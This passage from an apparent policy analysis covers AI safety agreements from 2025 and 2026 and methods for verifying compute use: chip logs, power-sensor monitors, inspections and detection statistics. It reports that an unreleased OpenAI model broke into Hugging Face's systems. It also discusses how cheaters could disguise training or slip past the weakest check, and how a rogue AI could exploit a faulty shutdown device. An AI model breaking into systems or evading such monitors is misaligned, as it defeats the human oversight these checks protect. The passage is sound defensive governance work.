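OpenAI's condition works in the opposite direction by letting the company do less if a competitor does less. In an April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune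 (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

These limits stop OpenAI from simply copying a careless competitor. But they are weaker than they look, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little to the overall risk. If several developers had the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for them all. OpenAI could argue that a safeguard does little good when customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, which is true for some kinds of misuse. The argument is less persuasive for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second escape could still do harm, however reckless the competitor had been.

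In May 2026, OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the second version of its framework, which it dates to February 2025. The company recommended some protections for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. It has since revised the framework, most recently in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that revision, welcomes the higher security standard but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to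 outsiders.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

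The appeal shows that many insiders would accept a joint slowdown, which should reassure a company that fears slowing down alone, but it doesn't show that their employers would keep to one. In the earlier payoff table, both cloud companies would gladly sign a call for everyone to fit shutdown equipment, but each would do better by skipping it once its rival had fitted it. People in a prisoner's dilemma and people in an assurance game can sign the same petition, so we can't tell from the signatures which game they are in.

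### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its clauses. Each company has to provide four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
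2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that someone fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump also signed, but all four layers are duties for the companies.

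These duties don't depend on what competitors do, unlike the conditional clauses in the companies' own frameworks. The signatories promised to carry them out whether or not the law requires it. They could probably promise this because an auditor and a board committee cost very little compared with a frontier model, and neither has to delay its release. Anthropic's July policy already provided for outside review of its risk reports, so even the third layer was partly familiar to that company.

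The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on five deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee's deadline is softer. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

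The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every December deadline even if its auditor hasn't examined anything yet. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may struggle to tell whether the company's internal standards are good. Because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, the accord gives competitors little information for deciding whether to spend more on safety.

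There is no penalty for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies against reporting incidents late or failing to correct them. One of the leaders is building a system for these reports, and a working group will deal with the accord. But the task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. The meeting started a 120-day period for settling the government's approach. That period ends in mid-February, shortly after the January deadlines, so the task force will know by then who missed them. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair may also let the industry set up its own body for safety standards.

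Microsoft and Amazon are the most important American companies that did not sign, although *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text. Both companies are among the five that own most of the world's AI computing power, so a project like part C would be very difficult without them. No Chinese developer signed either.

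The text's leniency is less surprising given who wrote it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who by Stan's account circulated a draft before the lunch while Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was satisfied that the companies were accepting responsibility. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, signed but told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

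Zuckerberg defended the accord as only a start, but one that the whole industry could accept. The ozone treaty lends this some support. It first required a 50% cut in CFCs, and within three years its members had agreed to phase them out entirely. However, it had penalties for outsiders and a duty to report production and trade figures from the start. The accord has neither, so its members would have to add the means of enforcement as well as stricter duties. For now it looks like one of Barrett's treaties with many members and modest demands.

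### The Paris Declaration

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a broader text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It lists as signatories nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The signatories declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is close to Critch's starting point. Unlike the accord, the declaration gives states and companies different duties.

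Its first part concerns testing. The signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on existing frameworks. They also agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This could help with the problem the AI institutes had when they scored the same model differently. But the signatories don't say who will write the framework, and they list only what the repository "could" contain.

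The second part, on responsibility, contains the strongest promise in the text. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This promise adds public weight to demanding standards where an authority has set them, but signatories have nothing to comply with in countries that lack standards. Governments only "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

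Developers make two firmer promises here, to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is the closest either text comes to part C of the running example, although it covers only a developer's own operations and leaves the developer in control of the shutdown. Developers qualify their support for independent evaluators more heavily. That support applies where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with existing arrangements, so a developer that already refuses certain kinds of access could argue that it may keep refusing them.

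Developers merely acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards from openly available models. They promise to work on clear internal governance with independent oversight, but set no deadline for putting it in place.

The third part covers warnings. All signatories commit to sharing information and to early-warning systems, but they agree only to explore whether a permanent mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments promise secure channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is one of the few duties a government could carry out immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

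| | White House accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Six companies | Nine states and nine companies |
| Clearest duties | Hire an auditor, form a safety team | Disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms, protect whistleblowers |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, agreed two months after signing | None |
| Depends on others acting | No | No |
| Penalty | None | None |
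| Notable absentees | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers | United States, China, Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the Paris discussions but that his government didn't sign. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that it is too weak. Macron argued for it on the grounds that the participants agreed about the danger and had made commitments on evaluation, warnings and responsibility.

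CeSIA's objection is hard to answer as far as commitment goes. A company that ignored the declaration would lose only some reputation, and its competitors in the United States and China would be under no pressure to join. The declaration may still be useful for coordination. If the signatories do adopt a common format for test results and a common way to classify incidents, a later, stricter agreement could refer to both, and a government that wanted to join would have less to negotiate.

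### Commitments for the running example

The five actors might use the treaties as models for binding themselves more firmly. Part A needs the least commitment, because repairing software is worthwhile even if the other parts fail. The AI developer and the operator of the critical systems can start immediately, and a subsidy could pay for repairs the operator would otherwise put off.

Parts C and D need a condition for taking effect, which could be a fixed date, provided that X and Y have both ratified and that companies running, say, 80% of the registered computing power have signed. Naming X and Y gives each of them a veto, as the test-ban treaty does for the states it names, but this is unavoidable when nobody else can make rules for Y's territory. The companies don't need to be named. Requiring a share of computing power, as the ozone treaty required a share of consumption, would stop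 one cloud company from blocking the project while ensuring that the early signatories weren't a small minority.

The chip maker could penalise cloud companies that stay out by selling only to data centres that have fitted the equipment. A company that stayed out would soon have outdated machines, and skipping the equipment would no longer win it customers. Few treaties have such a strong penalty available, and it is possible here because so few companies make advanced chips. State X would probably have to impose the rule itself because of competition law. It might also have to compensate the chip maker for lost sales, or the chip maker would have a reason to lobby for exemptions.

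A threat to cut off chips would work badly against State Y, which would see it as coercion by a rival and have more reason to build its own supply. Once Y had that supply, the threat would be empty. An offer like the one the ozone fund made to China and India seems more promising. X could help pay for devices built by Y's own manufacturers, and provide more money once Y ratified.

Funding would also address the states' reluctance to go first. A fund could pay most of the cost of the first few installations in each state and less for later ones, so that going first was no longer the most expensive choice. It should pay only for devices that work, and each state's duty to continue should depend on the other's progress. Both conditions require someone to be able to check what is inside the buildings in X and Y.

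## Checking that each part has been done

Suppose the cloud company reports that it has fitted working shutdown equipment in all 100 of its data centres in State Y. Officials from State X could visit a few, press the button and watch the machines shut down. They would then know that those devices worked that day, but not whether someone disconnected one after they left, or whether Y has another data centre that nobody has told them about.

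### Three kinds of claim

A partner in a joint project may need to check three different claims, and good evidence for one can be nearly useless for another:

- **Something exists and works.** The shutdown device is in the building and cuts the power.
- **Something isn't happening at a known place.** Nobody has bypassed the device, and the data centre isn't training a model that its owner hasn't declared.
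- **Nothing is hidden.** Y has no other large data centres.

Showing that something exists is easiest, because whoever built it knows where it is and wants others to see it. Inspectors don't need to see every example. If 10 of the 100 devices don't work, tests in 10 randomly chosen buildings have a 67% chance of finding at least one faulty device, and tests in 20 have a 90% chance. But if only one device is faulty, tests in 20 buildings have an 80% chance of missing it. Random tests can therefore catch a company that has done poor work throughout, but they are a poor way to find a single faulty device, which may be enough for a rogue AI to exploit.

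Inspectors can show that something isn't happening only if their evidence covers the time between visits. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras for this, and both could help show that nobody had touched a shutdown device. Checking what the machines are computing is much harder. Without special tools, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations, and a rack of chips training a new model looks just like one answering customers' questions.

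A claim that nothing is hidden gives X no particular place to inspect, so for part B, X would have to rely on comparing Y's register with the chip maker's deliveries. If the chip maker has delivered 500,000 chips to Y and the register accounts for 96% of them, the remaining 20,000 may be broken, in transit or badly recorded, but they could also be hidden.

Part A, the software repairs, contains an easily overlooked claim of this kind. Y can check a repair by trying the old attack on a test copy of the software. But if the AI developer promises to report every flaw it finds, Y can't tell whether the developer has kept a few for X's intelligence services, because Y sees only the flaws that are reported.

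The three claims often occur together. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, considers a demanding agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Either state could prove that it had declared a particular run by pointing to the declaration, but proving that it had declared every run would be harder. The example assumes that both states want to avoid surprises, which might not be true if one of them expected a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly.

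### Accounting for computing power

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, turns these claims into a procedure for large data centres. It focuses on chips because large AI projects need thousands of them. Electricity has too many other uses to be a reliable sign of AI work, and a stolen algorithm takes up so little space that it would be easy to hide.

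The procedure starts with declarations. Every organisation that owns or uses a large number of AI chips reports what it has and what it does with them, including its models, data and code. It does this through technology that lets a verifier test the information without being able to copy it. The verifier then has four questions to answer:

| | Question | A violation it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
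| Declared uses | Did the chips really do the declared work? | A company describes one training run and carries out another |
| Declared uses | Does that work follow the rules? | A company openly releases a model without a required safety test |
| Undeclared uses | Did the declared chips do anything else? | A registered data centre trains a second model in secret |
| Undeclared uses | Are there any other large collections of chips? | A state builds a data centre and leaves it off the register |

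If all four checks give the verifier a satisfactory answer, no large use of AI chips can have broken the rules. However, a cheater needs to get past only one check and will choose the easiest. If three of the checks would each catch 95% of violations and the fourth would catch 30%, the chance of catching a careful cheater is about 30%.

A cheater could also split a violation between spare capacity in a registered building and unregistered chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each check below the limit for the whole agreement.

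The procedure covers only large-scale use, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The 20,000 chips missing from Y's register would easily be enough for that. But a small group of chips running a stolen model could also be dangerous, and might escape notice. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a forbidden result takes less hardware every year. Baker and colleagues therefore don't expect verification to keep any particular capability out of reach forever. They hope it can be used to monitor the most advanced systems while everyone else prepares defences.

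Even perfect verification can't make up for a badly chosen rule. One party might prove beyond doubt that another has trained no model above the agreed limit, but a model just below the limit might still be dangerous.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", or ways of answering the four questions. Each, if fully developed, could be used to answer all four, so the arrangement could still work if one layer failed.

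| Layer | How it would work | What exists now | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | The chips sign records of the work they have done | Security features on several makers' chips | Much stronger security, possibly in new chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | Early pilots | Access to proprietary connections, and ways to interpret the data |
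| Analog sensors | Instruments measure signals such as power use | Trials, some on a single chip | Tests in full data centres, and tamper-proof casings |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Programmes in many other fields | Protection that works against a hostile government |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Long use in other inspections | Evidence that they work against well-prepared liars |
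| Intelligence | States use agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | A way to convince other countries without exposing sources |

Records made by the chips themselves would be the most precise. A chip would start only with approved basic software, which would keep an accurate log. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have released or announced features like these, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of them to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But the features were designed for ordinary customers, not to withstand a government that has the chips in its own building and years to work on them. Lone researchers with small budgets have broken comparable protections. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. A flaw in the hardware usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120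 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because engineers can add them to existing data centres and design them purely for security. Sensors work best with a second method, in which the verifier re-runs random pieces of a declared job on a trusted computer and checks whether the results roughly match. The verifier uses the sensors to estimate how much work the chips did in total, and the declared jobs should add up to that amount. The estimate will always have some error, so a small undeclared job could go undetected.

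Tapping every connection would mean reaching some that chip designers keep secret or build into the same package as the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores the simpler option of tapping the link between all of a data centre's machines and the outside world.

The last three layers rely on the difficulty large groups have in keeping a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, and these lists leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. These methods need little new technology, and they also protect the technical layers, since anyone who wanted to tamper with a sensor would probably need help. They have a good record too, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from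 national intelligence services.

Staff who know about a violation can report it, but this safeguard is weakening. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that automation could reduce the number of people who know what an AI project is doing, and AI now writes most of the leading developers' code. They suggest that AI systems could also refuse to help with violations and report them, but whoever runs a secret project could try to remove that behaviour.

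### What the 2026 trials found

The technical layers have started to produce results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The sensor worked from outside the chip, without the operator's help. A program learned the current's pattern during the two states the operator had declared, idle and running a finished model, and then raised an alarm whenever the pattern looked different.

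The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches in which the chip was secretly training a model, including training disguised in five ways, even though it had been given no examples of training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

In 2026, two other teams tried the more obvious approach of showing a program labelled examples of both training and permitted work. Kimpson reports that they reached 97% and 98% accuracy but did much worse against some disguises they hadn't prepared the program for, with detection dropping to 43% in one case. A program that learns what honest work looks like is safer in this respect, because a cheat then has to imitate one particular activity and can't just avoid looking like training.

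The method depends heavily on the quality of the original recordings. If they leave out some permitted activity, the monitor raises constant alarms and the problem is obvious. If the operator corrupts them, the monitor may stay silent while training goes on. Inspectors can test the monitor by giving it work they know is forbidden, but this exposes only some of the possible faults.

The setting was also easy, because the model was tiny by current standards, the trial involved a single chip, and nobody tried to adapt a disguise to this detector. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two larger efforts. Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted Kimpson's chip, is building a system that taps the network of a rack of H200s and recomputes samples of their work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded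 team can attack it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures as well as the successes. X and Y would need this kind of testing before they relied on anybody's equipment. But few people do this work, and Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers.

### False alarms and missed cheats

The rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours is for a single chip, so a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour at the same rate. A large training run has to use many chips at once, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and react only when hundreds of chips raised alarms together. That would work less well if a harmless event, such as a software update, set off all the alarms at the same time.

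When most participants are honest, even an accurate check can produce more false accusations than true ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participating data centres are cheating. A check that catches 90% of cheats will flag 45 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of honest participants, it will flag about 48 of the other 950, so slightly more than half of the accusations will be false.

The remedy is to check the flagged data centres again before accusing anyone. A second, independent check of the same quality would leave about 40 cheats and only two or three honest data centres still flagged.

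Weak checks can also be useful when combined. If three independent checks each catch half of all violations, all three miss a violation 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the time, so together they catch 87.5%. But each added check is another chance of wrongly flagging an honest data centre. The table compares several ways of using the checks, assuming each wrongly flags 5% of honest participants.

| Rule for flagging a data centre | Cheats flagged, out of 50 | Honest ones flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are false |
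|---|---|---|---|
| One strong check flags it | 45 | 48 | 51% |
| A second strong check confirms the first | 40 | 2 | 6% |
| Any of three weak checks flags it | 44 | 135 | 76% |
| At least two of three weak checks flag it | 25 | 7 | 22% |

The best rule depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads only to a request for more records, it makes sense to let any one of the weak checks raise it. If it leads to sanctions, the states would want confirmation first. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with requests for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and partial penalties if doubts remain.

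As with a performer and its backup, the 87.5% holds only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Whistleblowers and interviews probably fail for related ones, because a government that can frighten its engineers out of reporting can also frighten them into lying in interviews. Suppose a fifth of cheats are so secretive that none of the three checks would catch them, though each check still catches half of all cheats. The three together would then catch about 76%. A power sensor and a whistleblower therefore make a better pair than two kinds of interview, which are more likely to fail for the same reason.

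### Inspectors now, instruments later

Most of the instruments aren't ready, so the states would have to decide what to do in the meantime. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and put up cameras almost immediately. They assume that any cheater would be a well-funded government, and also that leaders badly want an agreement, since otherwise no state would let so many inspectors in.

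They consider three goals. To find out where the chips are, they would track them from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. To check that no one is carrying out a forbidden training run, they would combine records, re-computation and physical limits. One promising limit would slow the connections between small groups of perhaps 128 chips, so that each group could still run a finished model but the groups couldn't efficiently train a new one together. To check a safety test, they would confirm that the tested model is the one in use. They don't think this last check would be very useful until the tests themselves improve, a problem the AI institutes also face.

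Scher and Thiergart also expect a ban to change how people train models. Today's largest runs take place in a few huge data centres, but someone breaking a ban would have a reason to spread the work among smaller ones. An agreement might therefore have to cover sites with only about 5,000 chips, which would mean many more buildings to check and many more inspectors.

The two reports agree on a lot, including following chips from the factory. Their main difference is over visits. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared sites as a supplement to stronger methods, while Scher and Thiergart put more weight on access because it is available today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) partly supports both views. It rates inspection as ready to use and notes its long record in other fields, but adds that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

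*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western authors, looks for arrangements that both governments might accept. It stresses that the two sides need to develop the verification methods in a way they both trust. The paper sorts the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Presumably, oversight is the work of inspectors and auditors, proof is technical evidence that a particular claim is true, and infrastructure is equipment that makes a violation visible or difficult. The running example would use all three. People would inspect the shutdown devices, a chip could prove which model it had run, and a slow connection could prevent two buildings from training a model together.

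Baker and colleagues' scheme is more useful for finding gaps, because each of its four questions needs an answer. The US-Chinese paper may be more useful for starting a negotiation, because two governments could agree on a few checkable claims long before a complete system. The US and China have hardly begun to do either. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to continue talking about AI safety, and that one proposal was a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would need very little verification, since neither side would have given anything up.

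Checks could also start with companies' own records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log all their computing by purpose and publish the totals, with auditors checking the logs. An agreement to slow down could then require a developer to cut research on new capabilities from, say, 66% of its computing to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version wouldn't withstand serious attempts to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That would be impressive for an audit, but 6% of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 72,000 H100 chips.

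Better monitoring instruments would make an agreement cheaper to keep. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean turning off whole data centres, because an inspector can easily tell whether a building is using power. With working monitors, the same data centres could go back to serving customers.

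Much current work therefore aims to show that chips are only running finished models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this kind of check alone. It would suit a complete halt to training, but if the states wanted to allow some training within agreed limits, they would need to check the training itself, which is probably harder.

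There are grounds for optimism about the longer term. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though some would require large investments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, so that governments can fill the gaps quickly once they have the will. Checks on chip exports could be a start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera, and suggests that such methods could later support a wider AI agreement.

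### Why inspection can be dangerous

A state may refuse inspectors even if it is keeping an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). To show that it is keeping the agreement, a state has to reveal something about its weapons, and its rival may learn from this where to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would reassure the rival without helping it attack, and often no such level exists.

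Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three very different settings: the great-power rivalry before the Second World War, the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's fears had some basis. In early 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

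Commercial secrets can also make checking difficult. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, reports that the United States rejected a way of verifying the ban on biological weapons, partly because inspections might have exposed companies' proprietary information.

The trade-off is sharper for AI than for missiles in one respect, because someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, not just knowledge of where it is. A list of data centres is less sensitive, though an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. In the running example, X and Y could therefore probably exchange their registers, but they should be far more careful about letting each other's inspectors near the models.

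An article in Lawfare also describes cryptographic methods that missile inspectors didn't have. They let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. Y could run a safety test on its model and show X only that the model had passed. This is already possible on a small scale, but only if both sides trust the machine that runs the test.

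### Equipment that neither side trusts

Arms controllers met this problem when they tried to work out how one country could watch another dismantle a nuclear warhead. The title of *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) suggests how difficult they consider it. An inspector has to know that the object in the container is a real warhead, or the host could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. But the radiation that identifies a warhead also contains clues to its design.

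Britain and Norway began working together on warhead inspections in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts and British experts played the inspectors, with a harmless radioactive source standing in for the warhead's plutonium. The two countries developed a device called an information barrier, which measured the radiation, compared the result with the expected value, and showed only a green or red light.

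A green light is useful only if both sides trust the device that shows it. The host worries that the inspector has hidden a recorder inside, and the inspector worries that the host has altered the device so that the light is always green. Each side therefore has reason to suspect a device supplied by the other. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host won't let the inspector take it away to examine it, because it might contain secrets.

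One remedy is to design the device together, make many copies, and choose at random which to use and which to dismantle. Suppose the host wants an even chance that the device used is a doctored one, so it doctors five out of ten. An inspector who dismantles three at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one doctored device, if careful examination reveals the tampering. Keeping the device as simple as possible also helps, because it leaves less room to hide anything.

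Data-centre sensors pose the same problem on a much larger scale. A tap on Y's network could copy Y's models or disrupt its machines, while Y could feed the tap false data. Baker and colleagues suggest much the same remedies as the warhead experts: simple, open designs that both sides have examined, dismantling of randomly chosen devices, and no internet connection. For more complicated tests, they propose a computer inside two layers of security. The verifier would supply and guard the machine, and the host would guard the room around it and control everything that left the room. But an information barrier measures one object for a few minutes, whereas a network of sensors might have to watch millions of chips for years.

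Giving the verifier its own control over shutdown equipment would let it enforce compliance as well as check it. Baker and colleagues suggest that any such enforcement action should need several parties' approval.

### Watching the result instead

Some violations leave traces that inspectors can measure without going inside. Members of the ozone treaty, for example, had promised to stop making the chemical CFC-11, and after 2010 they reported almost no production. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling too slowly to fit those reports. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, evidently because somebody was making it again.

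Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped to narrow down the source. Matthew Rigby and his colleagues combined the stations' readings with wind records and showed in 2019 that emissions from eastern China had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained 40% to 60% of the global increase. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese manufacturers of insulating foam who admitted using the chemical. China's government tightened its enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from the region had dropped back to about their earlier level. Global emissions fell by around 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

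The foreign scientists who discovered this didn't need any government to let them into a factory, and false paperwork couldn't affect their measurements. But they could trace the emissions only to a region, so others had to find the companies. Much of the world had no monitoring station close enough, and researchers could not trace the rest of the increase with the same confidence. The scientists published their first findings more than five years after emissions began to rise. The ozone layer can survive a delay of that length because the damage builds up gradually, but with a rogue AI, even five days might be too long.

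Outcome checks would still suit some parts of the running example. With the operators' permission, independent testers could measure whether known attacks on banks and power grids fail more often after part A. An unannounced drill could show how many data centres shut down when ordered to. It would be better to hold drills in a few buildings at a time, and to warn hospitals beforehand.

Secret training can't be detected from a distance the way a gas in the atmosphere can. Satellites may detect the heat from a large data centre, but neither its heat nor its power use shows what the chips are doing. Looking at the products a company sells won't reveal a model it uses only internally. By the time such a model has visible effects on science, the economy or a war, the agreement may already have failed. There is therefore no good substitute for counting chips and monitoring their use when checking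 part B.

Governments have sometimes dealt with such a gap by promising only what the others could check. By early 1963, as Daley recalls, the disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union over a complete ban on nuclear tests had come down to how many inspections each could make on the other's territory every year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets would accept three. That summer they agreed instead to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. Both then continued testing underground for almost three decades. An AI agreement that covered only large registered data centres could similarly shift dangerous work into smaller ones.

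## How much trust is needed when checking is incomplete

No check in a data centre catches everything, so State X will at some point have to act without knowing whether State Y has done its part. It can still estimate how likely that is, and "trust" here means that estimated probability. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust in much the same way in 1988, as the probability a person assigns to someone else doing something, at a time when the person can't yet check and must decide what to do.

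Trust in this sense doesn't require goodwill. X can believe that Y wishes it harm and still be 90% sure that Y will keep an honest register, if honesty suits Y. Trust also differs from verification, which supplies evidence for raising or lowering the probability. A penalty for cheating can give X good reason to trust Y, but only if X believes that Y fears the penalty and that somebody would impose it.

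Y might fail because it never meant to do its part, or because it tried and couldn't. If X thinks Y is 80% likely to be willing and, if willing, 75% likely to be able, its trust in Y should be 60%. Friendly summits may raise the 80% but won't change the 75%, which depends on Y's engineers and factories and on whether its government can control its companies. China's illegal CFC-11 production may have been partly a failure of ability, since a government can sign a treaty sincerely and still not know what its foam manufacturers are buying. AI makes the two kinds of failure easy to confuse, because if a model escapes from a careless laboratory and attacks a foreign network, the attack can look deliberate.

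### The confidence threshold

The trust an actor needs depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let p be the probability that its partner will do its part, and call the actor's four possible payoffs:

- **R** if both do their parts;
- **T** if the actor shirks and its partner doesn't;
- **P** if both shirk;
- **S** if the actor does its part and its partner shirks.

On average, the actor gets pR + (1 − p)S by doing its part and pT + (1 − p)P by shirking. Doing its part is at least as good when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S), which in an assurance game means

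p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. P − S is what the actor loses by cooperating if its partner does not, and R − T is what it gains by cooperating if its partner does too.

In the earlier table of payoffs for shutdown equipment, a state had R = 8, T = 0, P = 0 and S = −2. Its threshold is 2 ÷ (8 + 2), or 20%, so X should fit the equipment if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that Y will too. For the cloud companies, with R = 3, T = 4, P = 0 and S = −6, the formula gives 120%. No amount of trust is enough for them, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Meetings to build trust between the companies would therefore not give them a reason to cooperate unless someone also changed the payoffs.

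Now suppose the devices have a weakness that Y's hackers could exploit. If both states have fitted them, neither will attack, because the other could retaliate. If only X has fitted them, it expects to lose a further 10. S therefore falls to −12 and the threshold rises from 20% to 60%, even though the cost of the devices and the value of the joint project haven't changed.

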